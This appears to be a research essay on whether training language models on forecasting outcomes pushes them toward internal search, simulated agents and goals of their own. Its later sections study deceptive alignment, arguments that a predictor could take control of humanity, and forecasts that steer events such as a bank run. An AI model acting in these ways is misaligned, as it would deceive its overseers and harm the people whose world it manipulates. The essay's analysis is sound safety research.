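| Original | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The trained model's articles improve the score by about 0.015, whichever model forecasts from them. Given the same articles, the trained model's forecasts are better by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from forecasting after the research is done. Some of that gain appears without articles. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. Without articles, the original model does worse than that and the trained model does about as well, so it seems to have learned to avoid confident forecasts when it has little information. Its advantage is larger with articles, which suggests that it also learned to use evidence better.

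This experiment can't show whether the trained model reasons about what people will do, because any such reasoning would be part of making the forecast. Levy's results suggest that information may matter more than capacity for computation. After training on market prices, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all reached about the same level. Levy argues that the short news summaries they received limited all of them. The trained models' forecasts also followed the summaries when the summaries were wrong. One summary incorrectly stated that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down, and the model forecast 100% when the market price was below 1%.

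### What the reasoning text contains

Afifi and colleagues print their trained model's full reasoning on one question, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cut-off of 11 June. The model started at 15% because Trump had abandoned the earlier nuclear agreement, and dropped to 8% after reading about past hostility. It then found an April report of new negotiations and jumped to 75%. It finally submitted 20%, because the talks went through mediators and the question required Trump to be there in person. No such meeting took place. Claude Opus 4.5 had given 35%.

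Most of this reasoning is finding evidence, updating on it and reading the question carefully. Trump's preference for acting unilaterally appears only as a rule of thumb. A simulated search would have listed what Trump or the Iranian government could do next and compared those options by what each side wanted.

One example isn't enough to tell what is typical, and the paper doesn't print the untrained model's reasoning for comparison, although Afifi and colleagues released records of every attempt in their evaluations. Their instructions asked for a running probability and lists of evidence, so the format didn't come from training. Chandak and colleagues give a few examples of how reasoning changed during training, including one in which the model reasons about its Brier score. If a model compares possible forecasts by the score they would earn, it is searching over its own outputs rather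 than simulating anyone else.

The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how the model reaches its forecast. After Turtel, Franklin and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, far fewer forecasts were extreme, but some of the reasoning switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. They had to add penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations, evidently because rewarding accuracy alone did not keep the reasoning readable.

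Training made OpenForecaster's forecasts more consistent on most of ten logical checks, but less consistent between an event and its opposite. If the model had derived both forecasts from the same simulation of the people involved, they should have added up to 100%, so the inconsistency is a clue that it did not.

### Search in the text and search in the network

If a trained forecaster did write out a search, it might have learned to do so before it trained on any outcomes, either from human text or, for the Qwen3 models, from earlier reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. GRPO can only reward attempts that the model makes, so it builds on what the model already does. Suppose one attempt in four works out which supplier the purchasing manager would find cheapest, while the others rely on how often the manager renews. If working it out gives better forecasts, training will make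 it more common. To find out what outcome training adds, researchers would have to compare how often a model's reasoning lists an actor's options before and after training.

GRPO also selects a whole forecasting procedure, which differs from training a network to output a probability in one forward pass. The model can compare the suppliers one at a time in its written reasoning, so the whole search doesn't have to fit into the network's layers. AlphaBet can also write a program to run a simulation, which would put the search outside the network altogether.

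The definition of selection pressure toward search given at the start compares models with equal computing time, and written reasoning has to count toward that time. In *Do Your Own Research*, trained and untrained models both averaged about 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of output per question, so training doesn't seem to have led to much longer written searches.

A search in the written reasoning would show that outcome rewards can favour searching. It wouldn't show that the network had learned to search within a forward pass, as Leela partly does when it looks ahead. Written reasoning without a search doesn't rule out an internal one either, because the network might work out what a party leader will do and write down only the conclusion.

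None of these studies looked inside a trained forecaster for internal search or simulated actors. They measured forecasts and sometimes published the models' reasoning, but reported no experiments like the probing and activation patching done on Leela. Similar experiments should be possible on the openly available models. For example, researchers could give a model two versions of an article that differ only in what a party leader wants, then use a probe to test whether the network represents the leader's likely decision before the written reasoning mentions it. They could then patch that representation from one version into the other to test whether the forecast depends on it.

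## Is the pressure toward search stronger for outcomes than for human text?

The language models that forecast elections and court cases learned from an enormous amount of human text before they trained on any outcomes. If predicting that text already rewards a model for searching, training on outcomes may add little pressure to search.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it, so a model trained on human writing needn't be limited to the ability of the people who wrote it. (GPTs are the family of language models behind ChatGPT.) One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author of a line picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right gets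 8,633 first and has to find the factors to predict the rest. If it tries the primes in order, it finds 89 on the 24th attempt.

That procedure is an internal search in which the options are primes and the test is whether one divides the number exactly. The writer only had to multiply the primes, so predicting a text can require a search that writing it did not.

Yudkowsky's other examples include news stories, which report events that perhaps nobody could have predicted, and the results sections of scientific papers. He also points out that people spend hours or days on some texts, while a model has to predict each word in a single forward pass.

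Predicting outcomes in news stories is a tiny part of a model's training. A report on a court's decision might run to 800 words. At an assumed two bits of loss per word, that is 1,600 bits, of which at most one comes from whether the court upheld or overturned the earlier judgment. The rest comes from names, background and wording. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point with a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. A person testing the model cares whether it can name the country, but the word "rainy" contributes just as much to the loss. When a model is trained to predict only the outcome of a case, all of the loss comes from the court's decision.

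### A hard task can exert no pressure

People who replied to Yudkowsky accepted that perfect prediction of text is beyond human ability, but questioned how much can be inferred from this about what a model will learn. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that a predictor with limited resources uses them where they reduce its loss most. Yudkowsky had imagined someone making up nonsense words, and a mind so capable that it could give the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%. Kulveit thought a realistic model would devote hardly any resources to this, because learning to do it would take vast amounts of data and computation. The same goes for people's random slips, which Kulveit compared to lottery numbers. Systematic errors are different, because the easiest way to predict them is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

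Kulveit also noted that human brains learn partly by reducing errors in predicting what they will sense. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* develops this comparison. Perfect prediction would be just as impossible for a brain, and we can learn little from that about how people think.

Paul Christiano gave the clearest example in the same discussion. In his game of rock paper scissors, a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a trained model that wins a third of its games is just guessing, so we learn nothing interesting about the model from the difficulty of perfect play.

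A model that guesses the opponent's move has a log loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Breaking the encryption would reduce this to zero, but no known search could do that with the computation available to the model. Search therefore can't lower the loss, so there is no selection pressure toward it.

A small change to the game would reverse this. RSA software normally mixes random data into each message. Without that step, a player could use the public key to encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in turn and see which result matched. A model with enough computation to do the encryption would then win every game by searching over three options.

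The list of primes is similar. A model can memorize that 15 is 3 times 5, and no known method could factor a 600-digit product of two large primes in a forward pass. Search can improve the model's predictions only for numbers between these extremes.

In later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, critics and defenders agreed that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. They disagreed about Yudkowsky's claim that the task is harder than being a human, with critics objecting that people also face tasks they could always do better. The point they agreed on isn't enough to establish pressure toward internal search, because room for improvement creates that pressure only if a search small enough for the model to run would supply some of the improvement.

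### Copying a search, or searching in order to copy

Christiano also asked where a language model's useful reasoning comes from, which the training task can't settle. A model might reason in order to predict what a person will write, or it might reason by predicting what a person would write, because it has learned to copy useful steps from people. In the second case, the steps would lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people.

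Suppose the purchasing manager's files are full of memos such as "A is cheapest but can't deliver until May. B costs a little more and can deliver on time, so we'll take B." A model trained on these memos can write a similar one about new suppliers and reach a sensible choice. It optimizes by imitating how people compare options, and the search takes place in the text, one short step at a time. Now suppose the files contain only price quotes, delivery dates and one-word orders. To predict "B" from these, the model may have to do the whole comparison inside the network, in which case it imitates the manager by optimizing.

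In an April 2023 reply, Christiano proposed a test that compares two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while thinking through the same story step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano expected each approach to do better in some ways, because a language model also knows things about news stories that people don't and can use them in a direct forecast.

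If a model forecasts better after writing out its reasoning, the improvement could also come from the extra forward passes. An experimenter could partly control for this by having the model write the same number of irrelevant words before its direct forecast.

In 2022, Christiano judged that it was much easier to get the language models of the time to optimize by having them imitate people who optimize than by making them solve a hard problem to predict what someone would do. He expected this to change eventually, because a good enough predictor would have little use for the steps a human would take, but he thought AI might transform the world well before then.

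### What reinforcement learning has changed

Christiano's judgement was about models trained mostly to predict text. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that by 2024 the question of what a model trained only on human text could do was "academic", because developers were already adding synthetic data and training on human feedback. Developers now also use large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model's written reasoning may begin as a copy of human steps, but training then favours the steps that lead to right answers. If such a model forecasts better after writing out its reasoning, the improvement could come from this training as well as from imitation.

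Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, argues that imitation still accounts for most of what LLMs can do. In an invented example, a model with random parameters has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task. Training on text raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. In bits, text contributes about 322 (log₂(10⁻³/10⁻¹⁰⁰)) and reinforcement learning about 10 (log₂(0.9/0.001)). Those ten bits still turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

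Byrnes also cites an experiment in which models trained without reinforcement learning could usually solve the same problems as models trained with it if they had many attempts, up to around a thousand. Another study looked inside the models and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has. Byrnes cautions that these experiments used older, openly available models.

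Another study reports that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the original model never finds, however many attempts it makes. Byrnes doubts that such solutions need new kinds of reasoning. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it solves the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts. Raising the success rate to 95% per step lets it solve the problem 36% of the time, without adding any step it couldn't already do.

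In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader objected that the number of bits is a poor measure of importance. Many of the bits from text concern facts such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while a general method of reasoning might take few bits to specify and change everything a model does. This objection is persuasive but compatible with the division of labour Byrnes describes. Text can supply the steps of a search, such as listing suppliers or checking a delivery date, while rewards for correct answers determine when the model uses them.

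### Visible and hidden steps

Outcome data show how an event turned out but not how anyone decided. Human text sometimes shows the deliberation too, which makes each prediction easier. When a memo shows that supplier A can't deliver until May and supplier B can deliver on time, predicting that the manager will choose B takes hardly any computation. Written deliberation therefore weakens the pressure toward search within a forward pass, but it teaches the model to search in writing.

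When the steps are hidden, internal search can reduce loss more but is harder to learn. In the star-graph experiments, models trained only on final answers failed on graphs with six steps, while models trained on written-out backtracking solved graphs with 20.

Much human text also leaves out the steps behind a result. A newspaper usually reports that a company chose a new supplier without describing the alternatives. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies a mixture of this kind, in which some training examples contain short reasoning about a task and others contain long reasoning. It analyses how reinforcement learning improves on text prediction alone in this setting.

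Training on outcomes can favour a search that is rare in human text. Suppose 5% of the texts about a type of decision compare the options in full and reach the right answer 95% of the time, while the rest use a shortcut and are right half the time. A model that imitates these texts perfectly writes out the full comparison in 5% of its attempts, which is often enough for rewarding right answers to make it more common.

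### How strong is the search behind the data?

Records of human behaviour contain examples of search only at the strength humans can manage. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) predicts that models learning from human data will improve more slowly once they reach the top of the human range, because they can no longer copy better techniques. Reinforcement learning took programs for Go and Atari games past human level with no such slowdown. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues, as Yudkowsky does, that a next-token predictor's ability is not capped by that of the smartest authors in its training data.

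Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post used chess to debate how capable a model could become by predicting human text. The commenter titotal argued that an advanced language model trained on every game between humans, but none involving computers, would focus on modeling the psychology of a champion such as Magnus Carlsen and would lose to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the result before the events that led to it. If a game record names the winner first, a good enough predictor could play at superhuman strength when the record lists its side as the winner.

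Bayes' rule shows how the result affects the next move:

P(move | White wins) ∝ P(move) × P(White wins | move).

Suppose White plays a quiet move 80% of the time and wins half of those games, and plays a sacrifice 20% of the time and wins 90% of those. If the record lists White as the winner, the probability of the sacrifice is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.40), or 31%. To make this adjustment, a model has to estimate how likely White is to win after each move, so imitating human play partly requires predicting outcomes when the result is given. Knowing the winner makes good moves more likely, but the best move isn't necessarily the most likely. Here the probability of the sacrifice rises only from 20% to 31%, because people also win with the quiet move.

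Outcomes don't always come from stronger searches than text does. To forecast the winner of a game between two beginners, a model has to know what beginners overlook, and assuming perfect play could make its forecast worse. Similarly, search helped predict human chess moves mostly for the strongest players. How much search can improve a prediction depends on what produced the data. A share price can reflect the work of thousands of traders and their computers, and human ability sets no limit on how much search could help predict whether a bridge stands or a number is prime. When people write such facts down, search can help predict the text as much as it helps predict the outcome.

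### Coarse results

Simulating a search may not help a model predict a coarse outcome, even when that search produced the outcome. Suppose the purchasing manager is choosing among four suppliers, and the model's heuristics give each the same chance of winning. If simulating the manager's comparison reveals the winner, it removes two bits of uncertainty about the choice. If the model only needs to predict whether the winner is foreign, and two of the four are, the simulation removes one bit. If it only needs to predict whether the goods will arrive by Christmas, and all four suppliers would deliver by then, the simulation removes none.

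If the manager's comparison affects a result only through the choice of supplier, then knowing how the comparison came out can't remove more uncertainty about the result than about the choice. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. So for a single decision of this kind, simulating the search helps a model predict a record of the choice at least as much as it helps predict a record of the result.

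The condition often fails. In the GPS study, a search for the fastest route would have been better at predicting commuters' travel times than at predicting their turns, so it gave information about the result that didn't depend on predicting the driver's choice. Results may also depend on many people whose individual choices nobody recorded.

Text contains much more detail than a yes-or-no result, but much of that detail has little to do with the decision. A model that has correctly predicted how a court will rule still has to predict whether the reporter will write "struck down" or "overturned".

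### Counting the bits

The amount of information in a yes-or-no result depends on how uncertain it was. If an event has probability q, learning whether it happened gives on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

This is at most 1 bit, when q is 50%, and falls to 0.47 bits when q is 10%. So 10,000 resolved questions carry at most 10,000 bits, or about 4,700 if the events have a base rate of 10%. If we assume two bits per token, a trillion tokens of text carry two trillion bits, 200 million times the maximum for the questions. The 5,120 questions in *Future-as-Label* carried at most 640 bytes of information about what happened, about the size of a paragraph of plain text.

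The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar comparison for reinforcement learning in general. It estimates that a language model can learn about three bits from each token for most of its training on text. A problem that the model either solves or fails gives at most one bit, and the model may have to write more than 10,000 tokens to get it. Partial credit could raise this limit, because a reward with many possible values can carry more information. In forecasting, the log loss can take many values, but it depends only on the model's own forecast and whether the event happened, so it still gives at most one bit about the world. More attempts at the same question give no further information about the outcome.

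These figures are upper limits, and some bits are more useful than others. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, notes that reinforcement learning often produces large improvements within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within ten. Millidge's explanation is that the few bits from a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits from text concern other things and act as noise. But learning from so few bits works only if the model is already close to success, because a reward carries far too little information to teach it language from scratch.

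Luck also makes the bits from forecasting less useful. In the earlier example of bills with a 70% chance of passing, splitting them into groups with 80% and 60% chances reduces log loss by only about 0.035 bits per bill. This expected advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 320 bills. A data set of 10,000 questions is enough to show that one forecasting method is slightly better than another, but building a method from nothing has to bring a much larger benefit.

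### When outcomes push harder

The effect of search on the average loss has a simple form, leaving aside what the model gives up to make room for the search:

average saving = (share of predictions that search improves) × (bits saved on each).

The next table compares text with the bills. The figures for text are invented, and both columns assume the same computation for each prediction.

| | Human text | Outcomes |
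|---|---|---|
| Predictions in training | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| Share that search improves | 1 in 10,000 | All |
| Saving on each of these | 1 bit | 0.035 bits |
| Average saving per prediction | 0.0001 bits | 0.035 bits |
| Total saving | 100 million bits | 350 bits |

The average saving is 350 times as large for outcomes as for human text. This matters because a model has limited parameters and computation. If a text predictor uses some of them for search, it has less left for grammar, facts and style, which affect almost every word. If this raises its average loss by more than 0.0001 bits per word, the model predicts better without search, and selection pressure toward search is zero. A model that only forecasts bills has fewer competing uses for its parameters.

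The total saving is far larger for text, which matters for whether training can produce a search at all. The minimum description length principle, a rule for choosing between statistical models, favours a more complicated model only if it saves more bits on the data than the added complexity takes to describe. By this standard, 10,000 bills would justify a search that takes at most 350 bits to specify, or about 44 bytes. That is very little for a whole search procedure, but it might be enough to make a model use one it has already learned. Gradient descent doesn't follow this principle exactly, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it fits Millidge's point that rewards work on models that are already close to success.

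Whether outcomes or human text push a model harder toward search depends on what the model already knows. Human text is more likely to produce search in a model that starts from random parameters, because text provides vastly more examples and some of them show the steps. Once a model has learned those steps from text, training on outcomes can push it harder to use them. This pressure should be strongest when the outcome is uncertain, depends on options the model can identify, and comes from a process that calculates better than the people who write about it. It should be weak when predicting the base rate is nearly as accurate as searching, or when the outcome is mostly luck.

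### A price, a ruling and a proof

A visible share price already gives a model most of the results of traders' reasoning. This limits what the model could gain from search, even though search seems useful when that reasoning is hidden and the process setting the price is stronger than any single trader. In the earlier example of currency forecasts, 55% accuracy would save only 72 bits over 10,000 forecasts, so the pressure toward search would be weak even if simulating traders produced the whole advantage. Predicting market reports may create no more pressure, because they often state how a price moved before explaining why, and a model can learn the usual explanations without anticipating any trades.

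A court ruling depends on a few identifiable people, and no price summarizes their deliberations. If a court overturns 70% of the judgments it reviews, each result carries an average of 0.88 bits of information. The text of a ruling often gives the judges' reasons before the final order, so a model that has read them can predict the order easily. A forecaster has only the arguments presented beforehand, and predicting the result from those pushes a model more strongly toward simulating the judges. Because the judges reason at a human level, copying reasoning steps from earlier rulings may be enough to make the prediction.

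Two things limit how strongly training on outcomes pushes a model toward search. A yes-or-no question about a ruling has the same answer whether the vote was unanimous or five to four, so it discards much of what a simulation could predict. The reasons judges publish may also differ from what decides their votes. If a judge's voting record predicts the result better than the legal arguments do, training on outcomes will teach the model to rely on the record, while training on text will still teach it to write the arguments.

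Judging whether a finished proof is valid takes no search, since the model only has to check each step. But forecasting whether a mathematical statement is true can reward search far more strongly than forecasting a price. If heuristics put the chance at 50%, finding a proof or a counterexample reduces the loss by a full bit, about 140 times the reduction from the 55% price forecast, and the answer doesn't depend on chance. Many proofs would take too many steps for a single forward pass, so the model would have to search in its written reasoning.

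Search also helps a model predict mathematical text, because an author may have spent months finding a line that the model has to predict at once. But published proofs seldom include the failed attempts, and the model has to predict the particular proof the author chose. If it only had to predict whether the statement is true, any valid proof would be enough.

Language models trained on both text and checkable answers have produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about distances between points. Byrnes observes in the discussion of his post that mathematicians could understand such results quickly using concepts they already had. We would expect this if the models learned the concepts from human text and learned to combine them in new ways from rewards for correct answers. However, those rewards were for solving problems, and a model trained only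 to forecast which statements are true would get the same score for a lucky guess as for a proof.

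## Would a search used for prediction acquire a goal of its own?

A navigation program searches for the shortest route to whatever address someone enters, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A forecasting model could similarly use search to work out which supplier a purchasing manager will choose, without favouring any supplier itself. The worry is that training might also give the model a goal of its own, which it would then use the search to pursue.

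### A search that could serve other ends

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a model could reuse its machinery for predicting optimizers to optimize for a goal of its own, and later online discussions strengthened that suggestion. People pursue many different goals, so a model that predicts them well is unlikely to have a separate search for each one. A general-purpose search that accepts any goal would be simpler. Much of what makes a search efficient also depends on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. A model that had learned such shortcuts to predict thousands of people would already have most of what it needed to pursue a goal of its own.

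One participant argued that even finding the relevant part of a simulated world and putting it into words could come to require general intelligence, and that nobody could then say what goal training would produce. A model that aimed to convince its readers might score about as well as one that aimed to inform them. Developers couldn't just penalise every search they found inside the model, because the model might need search to represent people.

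Another participant replied that the logit lens, the method later used on Leela, gives evidence against a separate translation step, because a language model's internal numbers are close to usable predictions even in its middle layers. The first participant accepted that the networks of the time probably ran no general-purpose search, but concluded that such networks couldn't become generally intelligent. Language models have since produced new mathematics, which weakens that conclusion, although they may do much of their searching in written reasoning.

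### A plan in memory

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) is the most detailed reply to these worries. It examines and rejects six arguments that a very capable model trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter attribute one of these to Yudkowsky and call it the Rational Subroutine Argument. According to this argument, if a model can simulate people working out how to reach their ends, then some subroutine inside it has that ability. The subroutine will probably discover that the best way to reach its own ends is to gain control over people, and will then do so.

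Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning subroutine must be given a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what each action would do. Their example is a subroutine that plans how to get computers manufactured using a keyboard with access to email and a bank account. It might return a perfect list of keystrokes, but no computer gets made until something sends the emails and moves the money. There is no reason in the argument to think that any part of an imitator would carry out the plan.

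The same goes for the purchasing manager. The goal is a low price, the actions are the possible orders, and the model of effects consists of prices and delivery dates. The subroutine returns "B", which is only a value in memory. The rest of the network uses it as evidence about the manager and raises the probability of supplier B.

The exception is a subroutine whose available actions are of the form "write these values into this computer's memory", because returning the plan then also carries it out. But that subroutine would be no use for predicting the manager, who chooses among suppliers.

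Cohen and Hutter also think the argument confuses two kinds of planning. People plan reasonably well but a bit lazily, and they never use every resource in reach, so only planning of that kind helps to predict them.

### Looking no further than the forecast

A predictor might have a goal even if it never takes one from the people it simulates. Its computation is limited, so it has to select what to work on. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that any competent predictor will probably need something like planning to manage its own resources, which would make it a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". Its objective would be accurate prediction. Yudkowsky had earlier argued that even this objective could be dangerous, because a component that directs attention in order to predict well would find that controlling humanity and its resources would help.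 Cohen and Hutter call this the Attention Director Argument.

Cohen and Hutter respond by asking what such a component would learn about the effects of its choices. On a narrow view, a choice affects only the rest of the computation and the accuracy of the forecast. On a wide view, it also affects the outside world. Both views include a detailed picture of the world, since the component has to know about people to predict them. The wide view also has to connect every possible choice to some change in that picture. Knowing all about the Earth, including the computer on it, doesn't supply that connection, because that knowledge covers what the component actually does and not what would happen if it did something else.

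In the component's experience, none of its choices has affected anything outside the computation before it ended. The narrow view explains all of that experience and is simpler, so Cohen and Hutter expect the component to use it. A computation could in principle affect the world directly, for instance by disturbing the hardware it runs on. But engineers design computers to prevent this, and a component that didn't expect such effects would have no reason to look for them.

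### What carries over to outcomes

Cohen and Hutter first argue, more simply, that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept humanity's extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, so training for good imitation discourages this behavior. One critic objected that we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly had that much power.

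This argument about imitation doesn't apply to a model trained on election results or share prices, because the model isn't trained to reproduce anyone's behaviour, and an accurate forecast needn't resemble anything a person would produce. The point about lazy planning is also weaker here, because outcomes can come from processes that calculate better than people do. For example, a model might better forecast which of two trading programs will make more money by simulating a planner much stronger than any human.

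The reply about plans in memory still holds, because it doesn't depend on whose plan it is. A simulated trading program's decision to place an order doesn't affect the market, just as the simulated manager's choice doesn't affect supplier B.

The argument for the narrow view holds if a model trains on events that are already over, because nothing in the computation can change them. It is weaker for forecasters such as AlphaBet, which search the web and run code before they answer, although these actions mostly just gather information. It fails if people read the forecasts and react before the event. Their reactions then affect the forecast's accuracy, so predictions of the score based on the narrow view are wrong. A component that took those reactions into account would score better.

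Most outcome forecasters also start as language models, so they might keep some of the safety of imitation if further training leaves them close to the original model. Developers often try to ensure this with a KL penalty, like the one that keeps a chess search close to human play. But Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that such a penalty isn't a reliable safeguard when the original model is a Bayesian predictor.

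### Is accuracy an easy goal to learn?

If training does give a forecaster a goal, that goal might be accuracy or something else that happens to produce accurate forecasts during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that accuracy is unusually easy to instil, because a capable model needs a detailed picture of the world whatever its goal is, and the complexity of a goal is only what the model has to add to that picture. A model that aims to satisfy human preferences has to specify where to find those preferences and how to calculate them, while a model that aims to give high probability to the next observation has to add very little.

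This matters because of a failure that AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a simple long-term goal and does well in training so that training won't change that goal. The model can work out what its developers want as it goes, so it doesn't need a built-in description of their goal. If the developers' goal is complicated, omitting the description makes the model much simpler, so a preference for simple models may favour the deceptive one. If the developers' goal is prediction, the description is short and omitting it simplifies the model little.

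The claim needs qualifying, because a predictor must also represent how events become training data, a process that *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares to a camera. For a share price, the camera is simple, because the exchange publishes a closing price. It is less simple for news questions. In *Future-as-Label*, another language model judges the outcomes, so a forecaster that learned to predict that judge would predict its mistakes too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends making data collection as simple as possible. A deceptive model whose goal was to make paperclips would have to track how many there were, so it would need a camera too, and the comparison depends on which camera is simpler.

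Two other features of text prediction make deception less likely, according to the same paper. The loss scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and a model's knowledge of its own situation does little to help it predict text. But people plan for the long term, so a model that predicts them needs machinery for such planning, which gradient descent might repurpose. According to the paper, this is especially likely when reinforcement learning follows. A model might start by predicting what a helpful person would do, and training could then remove everything except the simulated person's optimization.

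Training on outcomes is usually reinforcement learning, but the reward is for accurate forecasts. The forecaster gets no reward for the simulated manager's desire for cheap parts, so this training creates less pressure to keep the manager's goal and discard the rest.

#### Might an agent be the simpler predictor?

In the 2022 discussion where Christiano compared copying a search with searching in order to copy, one reply argued that a preference for simplicity could favour agents. If training works roughly like Bayesian inference with a simplicity prior, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its starting probability. A complete description of a human brain is extremely long, but a reasoner who understood evolution and the wider world could infer many of the brain's features. A hypothesis consisting of such a reasoner might therefore be shorter than a direct description of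 the brain. If it were ten bits shorter, it would start out about a thousand times as probable.

The argument so far supports expecting a clever reasoner, but not one with goals. To get from one to the other, the reply relied on a theory that sophisticated reasoning about what is true can't be fully separated from reasoning about what to do. Anyone who doubts that theory can accept the rest of the argument and still expect a system that makes inferences without pursuing goals. The first half of the argument applies at least as well to predicting outcomes, since describing an entire economy takes even more information than describing one brain.

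Someone objected that a reasoner of this kind has to learn while it runs. Gradient descent is simple to describe but takes a lot of computation, so a penalty on computing time should predict what training finds better than a penalty on description length. Another person replied that an agent would probably add little to the huge amount of computation needed to emulate a brain. A third participant thought that the usual methods for keeping networks simple penalise complexity more than time, but that an algorithm too slow to fit into the network is excluded altogether. That limit is severe for a single forward pass. The large language models trained on star graphs could not learn to follow six steps.

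Cohen and Hutter discuss a more exotic agent-like hypothesis, which they attribute to Christiano. A predictor might suspect that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data so that they can insert a well-timed "mistake" that changes the world outside. To match the data so far, these beings would have to pick our world from a distribution of worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis that draws from the same distribution without the beings explains the data equally well and, in Cohen and Hutter's view, is much simpler.

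Cohen and Hutter use a similar argument against deceptive alignment. A deceptive network must contain a part that works out the correct prediction. During training, the deceptive agent's only useful job is to approve what this part produces. A fixed "yes" would do that job, so gradient descent should replace the agent with one or put its parameters to better use. The argument is the same whether the network predicts people or prices. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if the agent shares parameters with the part that predicts.

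A defender of the worry can reply that a deceptive agent could appear even if training doesn't reward it, as long as the agent is simple. In another online exchange, a critic answered that a model unable to make any plans about the real world would be simpler and would guess hidden data just as well. The two traced their disagreement to whether real-world planning requires anything beyond a good model of the world and a search over strategies. If it doesn't, a capable forecaster already has the ability to plan in the real world.

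### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it predicts, so even a model that aims only for accuracy can influence the world. Suppose a well-known model publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 95%.

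| Published forecast | Depositors | Chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | stay | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | stay | 10% | 0.130 |
| 60% | withdraw | 95% | 0.170 |
| 95% | withdraw | 95% | 0.048 |

Two of these forecasts are self-fulfilling. If the model publishes 10%, the chance of failure is 10%, and if it publishes 95%, the chance is 95%. Both are accurate, but the forecast of a run has the better expected score. The expected Brier score includes a noise term, q(1 − q), where q is the event's probability. A weather forecaster can't change q, but here the forecast determines it, so the model can lower the noise term by making the bank's failure nearly certain.

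*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a similar example in which a model predicts that the stock market will fall and the resulting sales make it fall. People may make a forecast of a fall come true even if they would all prefer a better outcome, because anyone who expects a fall does better to sell first. The bank's depositors are in the same position.

### When does training reward the choice?

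If a model trains only on events that are over, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes they are scored on, so training doesn't reward steering events toward outcomes that are easier to predict. The forecasters described earlier mostly learned this way. FutureWorld trained on live questions, so its forecasts could in principle have affected the outcomes if enough people had acted on them.

Even when forecasts affect events, ordinary training on the results doesn't necessarily favour the outcome that is easier to predict. *Predictors as Agents*, an online post, originally argued that a powerful predictor would choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast it could score best on, but its author later retracted this claim. Suppose a model predicts outcome A 70% of the time and outcome B 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. The new data then contain A and B in the same proportions, so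 training has nothing to correct, even if B is easier to predict in detail. The proportions may still drift, probably towards whichever outcome is simpler for the model to learn.

In the bank example, a model that starts at 30% moves down towards 10% because few failures occur, while one that starts at 60% moves up towards 95% because many do. The model doesn't compare the two endpoints in either case.

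Reinforcement learning can reward a model for choosing the more predictable outcome, depending on which forecasts are compared. Suppose the developers publish forecasts for many similar banks and reward each one for accuracy, without comparing it with other forecasts for the same bank. Forecasts of 95% will on average earn more reward than forecasts of 10%, so training will gradually teach the model to predict runs. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same question, all scored against the same outcome. If the published forecast is 95%, a 95% forecast beats a 10% forecast by an average of 0.72 on the Brier score. If the published forecast is 10%, it loses by the same average amount. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, training then strengthens whichever forecast the model is more likely to publish, and the run's predictability gives it no advantage.

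*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists other ways a predictor could come to steer events. Developers or customers might keep the models with the best records, which would favour models whose forecasts make the world more predictable. A model might also search internally for the forecast with the best expected score. It could have learned to do this from historical data, where its forecasts had no effect, and continue once people were acting on its forecasts.

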